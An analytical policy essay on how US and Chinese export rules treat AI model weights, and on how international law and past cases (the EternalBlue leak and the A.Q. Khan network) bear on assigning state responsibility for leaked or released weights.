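In August, the White House drew up a framework for testing the most capable models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, submission is voluntary and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The framework leaves out American open-weight models, though officials may include one later if it makes a leap in ability.

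The risk of irreversible spread would suggest roughly the opposite. A tester who finds a problem in a hosted model a week after launch can still ask the company to fix it, but testing a model with open weights is useful only before release.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar complaint. Some officials had hinted at export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry had campaigned against these measures. The article agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, which open models pose in ordinary use just as closed ones do.

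A practical objection to using export law for this purpose is that a developer that needed a licence for foreign recipients would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the files, so the release would no longer be open. A critic of such controls argues in Just Security that they would probably stifle American innovation without doing much about foreign risks, and would do little about misuse by Americans. The point about misuse by Americans is a strong one for domestic policy, but it matters less for a treaty, where the other parties mostly want to know what crosses the border.

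### China's draft catalogue

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue that its commerce ministry has revised several times since 2001. A technology export is a transfer of technology from inside China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and they need a licence for those it restricts. They may export all other technologies without a licence once they have registered the contract.

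On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, proposes adding 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of them and restrict the other 26.

China's proposed export rules would prohibit the export of AI technologies including large models trained on the country's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). They would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep changing it.

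The restricted group includes models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) and models with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold, although the draft names no models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would need a licence whatever their size. Technology that uses AI to help find security flaws would also need one.

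Officials may have trouble separating malicious code from the search for flaws, because a general model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can find a flaw and then write the program that exploits it. If officials decide that this hacking ability makes the model a prohibited technology, Z.ai could not export GLM-5.3's successor at all, but if they count the ability only as help in finding flaws, Z.ai could get a licence. The ministry says most of the new entries come with specific technical indicators, which should settle some cases.

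China's size threshold works quite differently from the American one in category 4E091, because the number of weights is a poor guide to the amount of training, especially for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Take a model with 2 trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model would need a Chinese licence but would fall well short of the 10²⁶ operations in the American rule. Now take a model with 400 billion weights that uses all of them for every token and trains on 50 trillion tokens:

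6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The model would have crossed the American threshold with only a fifth of the weights needed to cross the Chinese one. Two governments applying their own thresholds could honestly disagree about whether a release was a controlled export. The number of weights is easier to check, because anyone with the files can count them, while outsiders can only estimate how much training a model has had.

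### Whether posting weights is an export

The announcement of 16 October excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. That includes the weights of Kimi K3, for example, which people worldwide had been downloading since July. Taken alone, the exclusion does not make clear how the rules apply when a company posts a new model.

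The commerce ministry's spokesperson addressed open-source releases in a Q&A the same day, reproduced in full in JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The spokesperson listed several kinds of technology export that will qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, starting with making AI technology open source. Others include building a company's own data centres abroad and taking part in international standards work. Open-source releases would not need an automatic licence if they were not exports, so the ministry evidently regards the first publication of restricted weights as an export. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the draft the same way, with past open releases outside its scope and future ones eligible for automatic licences.

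American and Chinese law both allow weights to be exported freely once they are public, but they treat the act of publishing differently. In the United States, publishing weights removes them from control, and the publisher does not have to notify any official. In China, publishing restricted weights would itself be a controlled act, and the exclusion for public weights would apply only afterwards.

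The ministry describes automatic licensing with a phrase that roughly means "declare it and it goes out". Officials would learn about a release before it happened but would not normally examine it. Automatic licensing presumably does not cover prohibited technologies, which cannot be licensed at all.

Under the ministry's explanation, a technology export occurs when restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count, though a company that installed it on its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, website, app or software subscription does not count. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, which is a little surprising because the user does receive a set of weights, if a small one.

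| What happens | United States | China, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Traditionally a service and not an export, but Commerce required a licence for two models in June 2026 | Not an export |
| A company sends unpublished weights to a foreign firm | An export, but usually free of any licence since the end of 4E091 | An export; needs a licence if restricted, illegal if prohibited |
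| A company posts new weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations once published | An export; automatic licence if restricted |
| Someone abroad copies weights that are already public | Outside the regulations | Outside the catalogue |

The difference probably comes from what each government was worried about. In June the US government feared that foreigners would use a particular model for hacking, which does the same harm whether or not the attacker holds the weights. Beijing seems more concerned about keeping track of its technology and data while its companies go on selling services abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that leaving out API access could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally.

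The ministries published the catalogue as a draft and took comments until 15 November. Their announcement gives no date for the final version, which could change the size threshold or treat open releases differently.

### The registration rule

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register it on a commerce ministry website. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

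The announcement requires a company to register in four situations: when it licenses technology inside China for use abroad, when it sells ownership of the technology to someone abroad, when the owner or controller changes from a Chinese one to a foreign one, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The announcement does not mention open release by name. But an open licence permits people everywhere to use the model, so a company that publishes listed weights seems to be licensing them for use abroad.

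The form is poorly suited to open release. MOFCOM asks for the recipient's details, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. A company about to post a model on Hugging Face could perhaps enter zero for the value, but it could not fill in the other fields. Officials seem to have designed the form for ordinary contracts between two firms.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. English-language reports made this sound like a permit. The translation published by ChinaTechNews said the two had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and the headline said they were "cleared" to take their models abroad. The Chinese wording in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to saying that they had completed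 the registration formalities, their open-source release and their overseas licensing. This describes companies that filed a form and then went ahead. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, so the account's post is the main evidence for the registrations.

The announcement requires exporters to register before they export but does not mention any approval they must wait for. This matters a great deal for blame, because a permit means that an official considered the release and agreed to it, while a registration means only that the official could have known about it.

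DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approval for open weights. If DeepSeek's own managers give that approval, publication remains the company's choice, though a more deliberate one. If the government must give it, DeepSeek has gone further than the October announcement requires.

Large releases have continued under the registration rule. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters, which would put it above Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, and well above the draft's threshold. The Communist Party-owned newspaper presented the release as a national success and reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Nothing in the article suggests that officials saw exporting such a model as a problem.

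### What a licence means for blame

Suppose the United States and China had both signed a treaty that forbade transferring weights above some level of ability, and a company in each country then published a model that was over the limit. The US government could say that the company had broken no American law and had not asked anyone's permission. The Chinese government, under its own draft rules, would have issued a licence. It would find it much harder to call the release a private act, because its own records would include the name of the model, the date and the approval. (Whether a licence makes a company's act legally the state's own is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

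In explaining the controls, China's commerce ministry warned that if non-state groups obtained some of the listed technologies, they could endanger China's security and that of humanity as a whole. This warning would make it hard for China to claim later that it did not foresee the danger. There were signs of official involvement before the October draft. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not cutting off open models for now but is making clear that it can.

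Chinese officials could fairly argue that an automatic licence shows little approval, because it is granted without any judgement about the model. They could add that they had at least set up a system, while the United States had exempted publication altogether. It would be strange to blame only the government that kept records of its companies' releases, and not the one that had chosen not to monitor them.

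If an agreement holds states responsible only for the releases they license, the safest course for each government is to license nothing and know as little as possible. A treaty could avoid this by requiring every member to control the publication of weights above the limit. The lack of a licensing system would then itself be a breach, and the United States would have to change its exclusion for published technology before it could comply. An automatic licence would not be enough either, because officials would have to examine the model before allowing its release.

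Licensing also helps a government that wants to keep its promises. When weights appear online without a licence or a registration, the government can show that nobody had permission to publish them. This would not prove that the files were stolen, since a state that wanted to spread a model secretly would avoid licensing it. But investigators would have the developer's name and could ask why it had not registered, and the government could prosecute someone. In the United States, a company needs no permission to publish, so official records would not help to tell an open release from a leak, and other governments would have to rely mostly on what the company said.

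## Two earlier cases of blame: the EternalBlue leak and the Khan network

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts attributed to the US National Security Agency. A month later an attacker used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread malicious software to more than 150 countries. In February 2004 the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear secrets. His customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

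EternalBlue resembles a leak of weights because it consisted of files that a government wanted to keep to itself and that anyone could copy. The technology in the Khan case is less similar, because Khan sold machinery as well as designs. But Pakistan's defence was that a famous citizen had acted alone, and a government might well use a similar defence after a company releases a model. Neither the United States nor Pakistan faced serious consequences for the spread of its technology.

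### From the leak to WannaCry

The Shadow Brokers had been posting what looked like NSA tools since August 2016. The batch they published on 14 April 2017 included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in an update on 14 March. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, noted that Microsoft normally names the people who report flaws but had not done so for this one. The NSA is the obvious candidate, since it had the best reason to know that the tool had gone missing.

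The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 59 days after the update and 28 days after the leak. It used ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The attack hit between 230,000 and 300,000 computers, according to Just Security's *WannaCry and the International Law of Cyberspace*, by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Sean Fahey. The victims included Renault, FedEx, the German railways and the Russian Interior Ministry. In December, Fortune reported the White House's estimate that the attack had "cost billions".

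The worst-hit organisation was England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found disruption at at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. Another 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry, which stopped it locking more devices.

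The National Audit Office also found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the update. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed.

NotPetya, a second outbreak in June 2017, used the same flaw. An article in The Cipher Brief listed six overlapping groups that security experts blamed for it, including the companies that had not installed the update. The writer called the attack "undeniably NSA's fault" in the sense that it would not have happened this way without the agency's work, then asked whether that was important. Most governments acted as if the agency's role was unimportant.

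### Who blamed the United States

Microsoft did so within two days. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the attackers had used exploits stolen from the NSA, and compared the theft to the US military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles. Smith objected to governments stockpiling flaws instead of reporting them to the companies that could fix them. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report them.

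Microsoft had written the faulty software, so it had an interest in blaming somebody else, although Smith accepted that technology companies had "the first responsibility" for such problems. The missile comparison is fair about the duty to guard a weapon, but less apt about how a loss is discovered. An army can find out that a missile is missing by counting its stock, but that check would not reveal the theft of a hacking tool, because a thief can copy the tool and leave the original in place.

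In Beijing the next day, a journalist asked Vladimir Putin about the damage and about allegations that Russia was behind the attack. Putin replied that Microsoft had blamed US security agencies and that Russia had nothing to do with it (Kremlin transcript, 2017). He warned that genies created in secret laboratories could turn on their creators, and said Washington had rejected a Russian offer of a cybersecurity agreement the year before. Putin overstated Microsoft's criticism, since Smith had said where the tool came from, not that American agencies had carried out the attack. His answer also drew attention away from Russia. Nine months later, the American and British governments accused the Russian military of launching NotPetya, which had used the same leaked tool.

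The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint, writing that the NSA should shoulder some of the blame, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Express Tribune. China had a grievance, since WannaCry had infected about 30,000 Chinese organisations. But the newspaper also used the attack in a separate dispute, arguing that the United States had no credible evidence to justify bans on Chinese technology firms.

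No government is known to have formally accused the United States of an unlawful act over EternalBlue or asked it for compensation, even though the attack that used the exploit disrupted hospitals, police forces and ministries.

Arun Mohan Sukumar, an Indian analyst writing in The Wire while the WannaCry attack was still going on, thought that governments were applying a double standard. He asked readers to imagine that terrorists had captured a Pakistani nuclear weapon. He predicted that the G7 group of rich democracies would condemn Pakistan for lax security and that Pakistan would face sanctions, yet after WannaCry struck, the same countries had issued only a "tepid declaration" about cyber incidents in general. Sukumar argued that the United States had violated norms that UN members endorsed in 2015, which call on states to prevent the spread of malicious tools and to share remedies for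 flaws. But he conceded that these norms were far too weak to hold anyone responsible. The norm on sharing remedies also fits his complaint poorly, because a remedy had been available for two months.

*Scenario 07*, a later legal analysis from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, considers a hypothetical case with almost the same facts. Thieves steal one state's hacking tools, and another state's military uses them for ransomware. *Scenario 07* concludes that it would be difficult to show a breach by the state that lost the tools, because no general rule forbids a state to transfer such tools and the leak does harm only if somebody else decides to use them. The hypothetical state is in a weaker position than the United States in one respect, because it never warned the software makers.

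### Why blame settled on North Korea

On 19 December 2017, seven months after the attack, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, attributed WannaCry to North Korea at a White House briefing (White House, 2017). He said that the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. In *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017), the UK Foreign Office was slightly more cautious, calling it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, was responsible. North Korea denied any link.

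A reporter asked Bossert how far the NSA was to blame. "No, not at all," he answered, though he accepted that the government needed to protect its tools better. He argued that North Korea, not the United States, had taken a vulnerability, turned it into a weapon and used it recklessly. He also said that the government tells companies about almost 90% of the flaws it finds. When another reporter asked if this flaw had been among the 10% it kept, Bossert did not answer directly. He said that the flaw predated the Trump administration and that the attackers had assembled their tool from several sources, adding, "I don't know what they got and where they got it".

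The United States therefore led the accusation against the tool's user but never acknowledged that the tool was its own or publicly explained how it was stolen. Under an agreement on weights, other governments would want a state of origin to explain how a theft happened.

Bossert's moral argument is reasonable. Most people think a burglar who fires a stolen gun is guiltier than the owner who left it in an unlocked drawer. But they usually blame the owner somewhat too, and Bossert's answer didn't allow for that.

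Convenience was probably another reason to blame North Korea rather than the United States. Four of the five governments that joined the accusation belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, and the fifth, Japan, depends on the United States for defence. Some of them presumably keep hacking tools too and would not want a rule that punished a government for losing one. Bossert said the president had already used nearly every kind of pressure on North Korea short of starving its people, so accusing it could hardly make relations worse.

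Microsoft had also come to support the government's account, at least in public. It had traced the attack to hackers working for North Korea, and Bossert told reporters that Smith would appear beside him on television if they liked. Bossert said that a more open process for deciding which flaws the government would keep secret had reassured Smith. Microsoft could consistently blame North Korea for the attack and the NSA for hoarding the flaw, but by December the official account no longer included the complaint about the NSA.

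The governments also said very little about law, even when they accused North Korea. Schmitt and Fahey thought the attack had probably violated the sovereignty of several states, but that public evidence could not establish whether North Korea controlled the hackers closely enough to be legally responsible. They did not discuss American responsibility. Just Security's *Three Questions on the WannaCry Attribution to North Korea* suggests that governments may have avoided calling the attack illegal so that the public would not expect them to respond. Governments that were reluctant to accuse a hostile state of breaking the law after it had attacked hospitals were unlikely to accuse an ally that had lost control of a hacking tool.

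The penalties that followed fell on the attackers. According to the NCSC (2021), Britain's cyber security agency, by February 2021 the United States had charged three North Korean hackers and Britain had sanctioned Chosun Expo, a company linked to the Lazarus Group. Meanwhile, other hackers kept using EternalBlue. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a February 2018 report that an Iran-based group had added the tool to its operations.

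### What Khan sold

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations, or to about 90% for a bomb. The usual method spins uranium gas in thousands of high-speed centrifuges, which are hard to build. A country that can make or buy them has overcome one of the main obstacles to a nuclear weapon.

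Khan had acquired the technology through an earlier leak. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, recalls that the Washington Post identified him in 1979 as the engineer who had left a Dutch enrichment plant four years earlier with lists of suppliers and "probably blueprints". Khan later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and became a national hero as the father of its bomb. By 2004 the argument over blame was about Pakistan, and few people were asking whether the Netherlands was responsible for centrifuges in Libya. Responsibility for copied weights might fade in the same way once they have passed through several countries, particularly if each holder has altered them.

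Pakistan had built a network of foreign suppliers to get around other countries' export controls, and Khan used similar channels to sell. China Daily's *Pakistan's President pardons disgraced scientist* (2004), an agency report, cites a Pakistani military official who said Khan had confessed to supplying designs, hardware and materials through middlemen abroad. The network included engineers and other specialists in Malaysia, the Gulf states, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A.Q.Khan Publicly Confesses to Black Market Activities*.

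Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not bound by the treaty's rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Iran and Libya had joined and promised not to acquire them. As with EternalBlue, the clearest legal case was against the recipients of the technology rather than the state it came from.

### Whether Pakistan's government knew

Late in 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gave Pakistan evidence linking it to Iran's nuclear programme, and Pakistan began an investigation. Khan gave a televised confession on 4 February 2004. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004), he takes full responsibility and says "there was never ever any kind of authorization for these activities by the government".

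The value of that statement depends on why Khan made it. PBS (2004) reported that he agreed to speak in return for assurances that he would not be prosecuted. The Washington Times (2004) reported that he had first given investigators a different account, saying he did nothing without the knowledge of Pakistan's military chiefs, including General Pervez Musharraf, by then president. Years later, as he waited for a possible release from house arrest, Khan called the allegations false and said he had confessed under pressure. "If one person takes responsibility, you save the country," he told the BBC, as quoted in Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*.

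These three accounts cannot all be true, and Khan had a motive for each. Blaming the generals might have protected him from prosecution, clearing them secured his pardon, and the retraction helped restore his reputation. The other evidence is therefore more useful than his statements.

Much of the evidence about Khan's network points towards the Pakistani state. The army controlled the nuclear arsenal, and Western diplomats doubted that Khan could have dealt with three foreign governments for years without the army's knowledge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani nuclear scientist confesses to sharing secrets* (2004) quotes Ayaz Amir, a leading Pakistani columnist, who wrote that the world would assume the "knowledge or connivance of the top army brass".

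Pakistan may also have gained from the sales. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security, notes long-standing suspicions that Libya and Saudi Arabia helped pay for Pakistan's weapons programme and might receive technology in return. Many analysts also suspected that Pakistan gave North Korea enrichment technology in exchange for missiles. The Pakistani government denied it.

Other evidence fits the official account that Khan acted for money. He reportedly made millions of dollars from the transfers, and Musharraf said that investigators had questioned two former army chiefs and cleared them. Khan also had unusual freedom for a government employee, because Pakistan had long needed someone who could buy forbidden parts abroad without leaving a trail to the state. With secret suppliers, a large budget and little supervision, he could have hidden a good deal from his superiors.

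John Chipman, then head of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, took a position between the two. He said that Khan had acted as a government representative in some deals and an independent businessman in others, and that Pakistan's complicity "ranged along the spectrum". The state had authorised Khan's purchases for its own programme, but its part in his other dealings was less clear. A comment piece in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes this and calls the idea laughable, but it is still the most plausible reading because it explains how officials could have known about some shipments and not others. It also rules out a simple verdict of guilty or innocent, which suited those who wanted to close the case.

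### The pardon and Washington's response

Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after the confession. Khan remained under house arrest, and eleven other people, including seven scientists and engineers, were still detained. Musharraf said the IAEA was welcome to send officials for a briefing on Pakistan's own investigation, but he ruled out an independent inquiry or any UN supervision and refused to hand over documents. Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question Khan in person. Diplomats in Vienna said at the time that the IAEA had not even asked to interview him because it knew Pakistan would refuse.

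An observer would expect these refusals whether or not the army had been involved, because no nuclear-armed state likes foreign inspectors going through its secrets, and Pakistan's army feared for the safety of its weapons. A state whose leading AI laboratory had lost a model could face the same difficulty. Letting rivals inspect the laboratory might prove that thieves had broken in, but it would also show them how the laboratory worked.

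The US government accepted Musharraf's assurances that his government was not involved in proliferation. The White House spokesman, Scott McClellan, said "we value those assurances". Musharraf was an important ally in the war in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda, and had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003. American officials did not want to bring him down because they did not know who would control Pakistan's nuclear weapons next.

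They also wanted to stop the network, and only Pakistan could give them the help they needed. Arab News' *Powell Concerned Over Qadeer's Pardon* reports that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, called stopping any further transfers "goal No. 1". A public trial would have served justice, but it could have embarrassed the army and ended its cooperation. According to Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, Khan received his pardon in return for helping the authorities uncover the network. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* notes that Pakistan later supplied information that led to arrests in Europe and elsewhere, though only under American pressure.

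George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said that American spies had penetrated the network over several years, so the US government probably knew more than it said. It accepted the story of a lone offender because that let the American and Pakistani governments move on. In June 2004 President Bush named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons.

The American government declared Khan's network broken. But in 2007 the IISS found that only a few of the 40 people it had identified as his associates were in prison, and warned that some could go back into business after lying low, as DefenceTalk reported.

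India reached a harsher judgement. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, published by an Indian defence institute, argued that Pakistan's decision to close the case had concealed how far its state agencies were complicit. India is Pakistan's main rival and had good reason to want it isolated, so Mishra was no more neutral than the White House. Both were judging the same confession, pardon and refusal to hand over documents, so their disagreement suggests that the verdict depended at least as much on what each country needed from Pakistan as on the evidence.

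### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It deals with non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan fits that definition by Pakistan's account.

The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those that had never joined the weapons treaties. States may not support non-state actors who try to obtain, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such activity, and control the relevant materials, equipment and technology on their territory by keeping track of them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports. Each state had six months to send a first report to a new committee of the Council.

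Sukumar calls the resolution an admission that good intentions were no longer enough and that states needed a positive duty to keep such weapons out of private hands. In February 2004, Pakistan could defend itself by claiming that one man had acted without permission. After the resolution passed in April, a government making the same claim would be admitting that its controls had failed, and others could ask whether those controls had met the resolution's standard. An AI agreement could likewise require each member to control the laboratories on its territory. A leak would then raise questions about the state's precautions even if nobody could prove that the state had wanted it.

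Some governments objected at the time that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world. Pakistan, which held a temporary seat, shared this concern but voted in favour. That September, Pakistan passed a stricter export-control law.

Since then, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. Many countries that had no relevant laws in 2004 now have some. However, the resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures but does not define what would be enough. The committee has no inspectors, relies mainly on governments' reports about themselves, and cannot penalise anyone. The Council does not appear to have punished any state solely for having weak controls.

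The illicit trade continued after the rules changed. RUSI, a London defence institute, describes a European intelligence report which found that middlemen and front companies working for Iran, Syria and Pakistan were still approaching engineering firms for parts. The resolution's effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many sales would have happened without it.

Resolution 1540 does not cover hacking tools, so it was irrelevant to EternalBlue. It might cover some model weights, because the technology it covers includes items on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce a biological weapon. But no government seems to have tested that interpretation, and it would not apply to a model whose main danger was hacking.

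### What moved the judgement

Nobody seriously suggested that American officials knew WannaCry was coming, while plenty of people thought that Pakistani generals knew about Khan's transfers, but both governments escaped formal blame. A government's knowledge mattered less as grounds for blame than as a chance to limit the damage. If the NSA warned Microsoft, it gave computer owners a month to protect themselves before the leak, and critics would have had a much stronger case if it had kept quiet.

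Suspicion depended more on who benefited. The United States gained nothing from an attack on British hospitals, so even hostile governments accused it of carelessness rather than of planning the leak. Pakistan may have gained money or missiles, which made Khan's story harder to believe. Most leaks of weights would be more like the American case, because a state loses its advantage when a rival obtains its best model, though a leak to a friendly country would be more like the Pakistani one.

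Both governments benefited from cooperating afterwards, though each did so selectively. The United States shared its analysis of the attackers with allies but said nothing about the theft. Pakistan gave up middlemen but protected its own officials. Their partners accepted this because what they received was useful.

Accusers' other interests seem to have mattered most in deciding whom they blamed. Russia and China blamed the NSA while pursuing their own disputes with Washington, and America's allies blamed North Korea. The United States excused Pakistan, but India did not. Two cases cannot prove a general rule, and both involve the United States, which was the state of origin in the first and the most important judge in the second. A weaker country that lost a hacking tool, or a nuclear supplier that nobody needed as an ally, might have been treated much more harshly. Rivals under an AI agreement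 would have less reason to be lenient than Washington had with Musharraf, though they might still restrain their accusations if they wanted to save the agreement.

### Seizing and patching

Governments could recover much of what Khan sold. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme that December, and American aircraft flew equipment from the programme to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. If Libya had bought model weights instead, it could have handed over the disks and kept a copy to use.

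Physical equipment also carries evidence of where it has been. When inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, Iran said the traces came from second-hand parts. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. Copies of a model's weights carry no such traces, so nobody could tell leaked LLaMA files from official ones.

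Khan's designs were more like weights because they could be copied. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed files, including plans for nuclear weapons, that investigators had found on the computers of a family in the network. It could not be sure that nobody else had copies. But unlike weights, which are a finished product, a blueprint is only a starting point, and its owner still has to do years of difficult engineering.

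Nobody could recall EternalBlue either, but Microsoft could repair the flaw it exploited, and the update protected every computer that installed it. Although the update was free and took minutes, hospitals still went without it for two months. A leaked model has no single flaw that a company could repair to make it harmless. If the model could find new flaws in software, defenders would have to patch each one as it appeared, and no software update would help against a pathogen made with the model's help.

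This leaves a state of origin with less to offer after weights leak. Pakistan could help other governments find workshops and shipments, and Microsoft's update was already reducing the value of the tool the United States had lost. A government whose laboratory had lost a model could tell other countries when the theft happened, what the model could do and who probably had it. This would help them prepare, but the government would also have to admit how much it had lost.

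## When international law holds a state responsible for a leak or release

After EternalBlue leaked and Khan confessed, governments mostly assigned blame to suit their own interests. International law instead holds a state responsible for an act if the act counts as the state's own and breaks an obligation that bound the state at the time. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) explains how to apply that test and what a responsible state owes afterwards. The Commission is a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. The Assembly took note of the Commission's 59 articles in December 2001 without turning them into a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a fair statement of the law.

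Treaties and customary law, rather than the Articles, set out which acts are forbidden. A leak or release of weights can therefore be wrongful only if one of those rules forbids it, and at present none clearly does. Suppose several states sign a treaty promising that no model above a certain level of ability will spread beyond the company that trained it. A company in one of those states then publishes such a model, or a thief steals it.

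### Whether the company's act is the state's act

Attribution in law means treating a person's or company's act as the act of a state. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, which include its ministries, armed forces, courts, police and local governments. If an army laboratory posts weights online, that counts as an act of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly says that when a military cyber command uses autonomous weapons or software, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action.

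Under Article 7, officials who disobey orders still act for the state if they are acting in an official capacity. Khan ran a state enrichment laboratory, so Pakistan's claim that nobody had authorised his sales would not have settled the matter. A court would have asked whether he sold centrifuges as the laboratory's head or as a private trader. An engineer at a government AI laboratory who took the weights home and sold them to pay off debts would probably count as a private thief.

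Article 5 covers companies that the law has given some public power. The Commission's commentary uses the example of a railway company with its own police force. An arrest by the company's officers counts as an act of the state, but a ticket sale does not. Training and publishing AI models is closer to selling tickets than to making arrests.

An export licence does not turn a company's release into an act of the state. According to the commentary, Article 5 does not apply just because the law permits an activity as part of general regulation. If a Chinese company published a model under one of the automatic licences that Beijing has proposed, the release would still be the company's act. But the ministry that grants the licence is a state organ, so granting it is China's act. If a treaty forbade members to authorise such releases, granting the licence would itself be a breach.

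Under Article 8, a private person's act counts as the state's if the person was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, interpreted control strictly in a 1986 case about American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, organised and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets. The Court held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. A UN war crimes tribunal later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use it for state responsibility.

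By that standard, a government could pay for a company's chips, buy its products and praise open models without becoming responsible for a release. Owning the company would not be enough either, because international law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state by default. The state would be responsible if it used its shares to make the company publish. It would also be responsible if officials secretly told a private company to publish, but other governments would find that very hard to prove.

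Finally, under Article 11 a state can become responsible for a private act afterwards by adopting it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue until the United States met certain demands. The ICJ held that this policy made the continuing occupation an act of Iran. Approval alone is not enough. The People's Daily at most expressed approval when it presented Kimi K3.1 Pro's release as a national success. A government would come much closer to adoption if it put leaked files on its own servers and invited its allies to download them.

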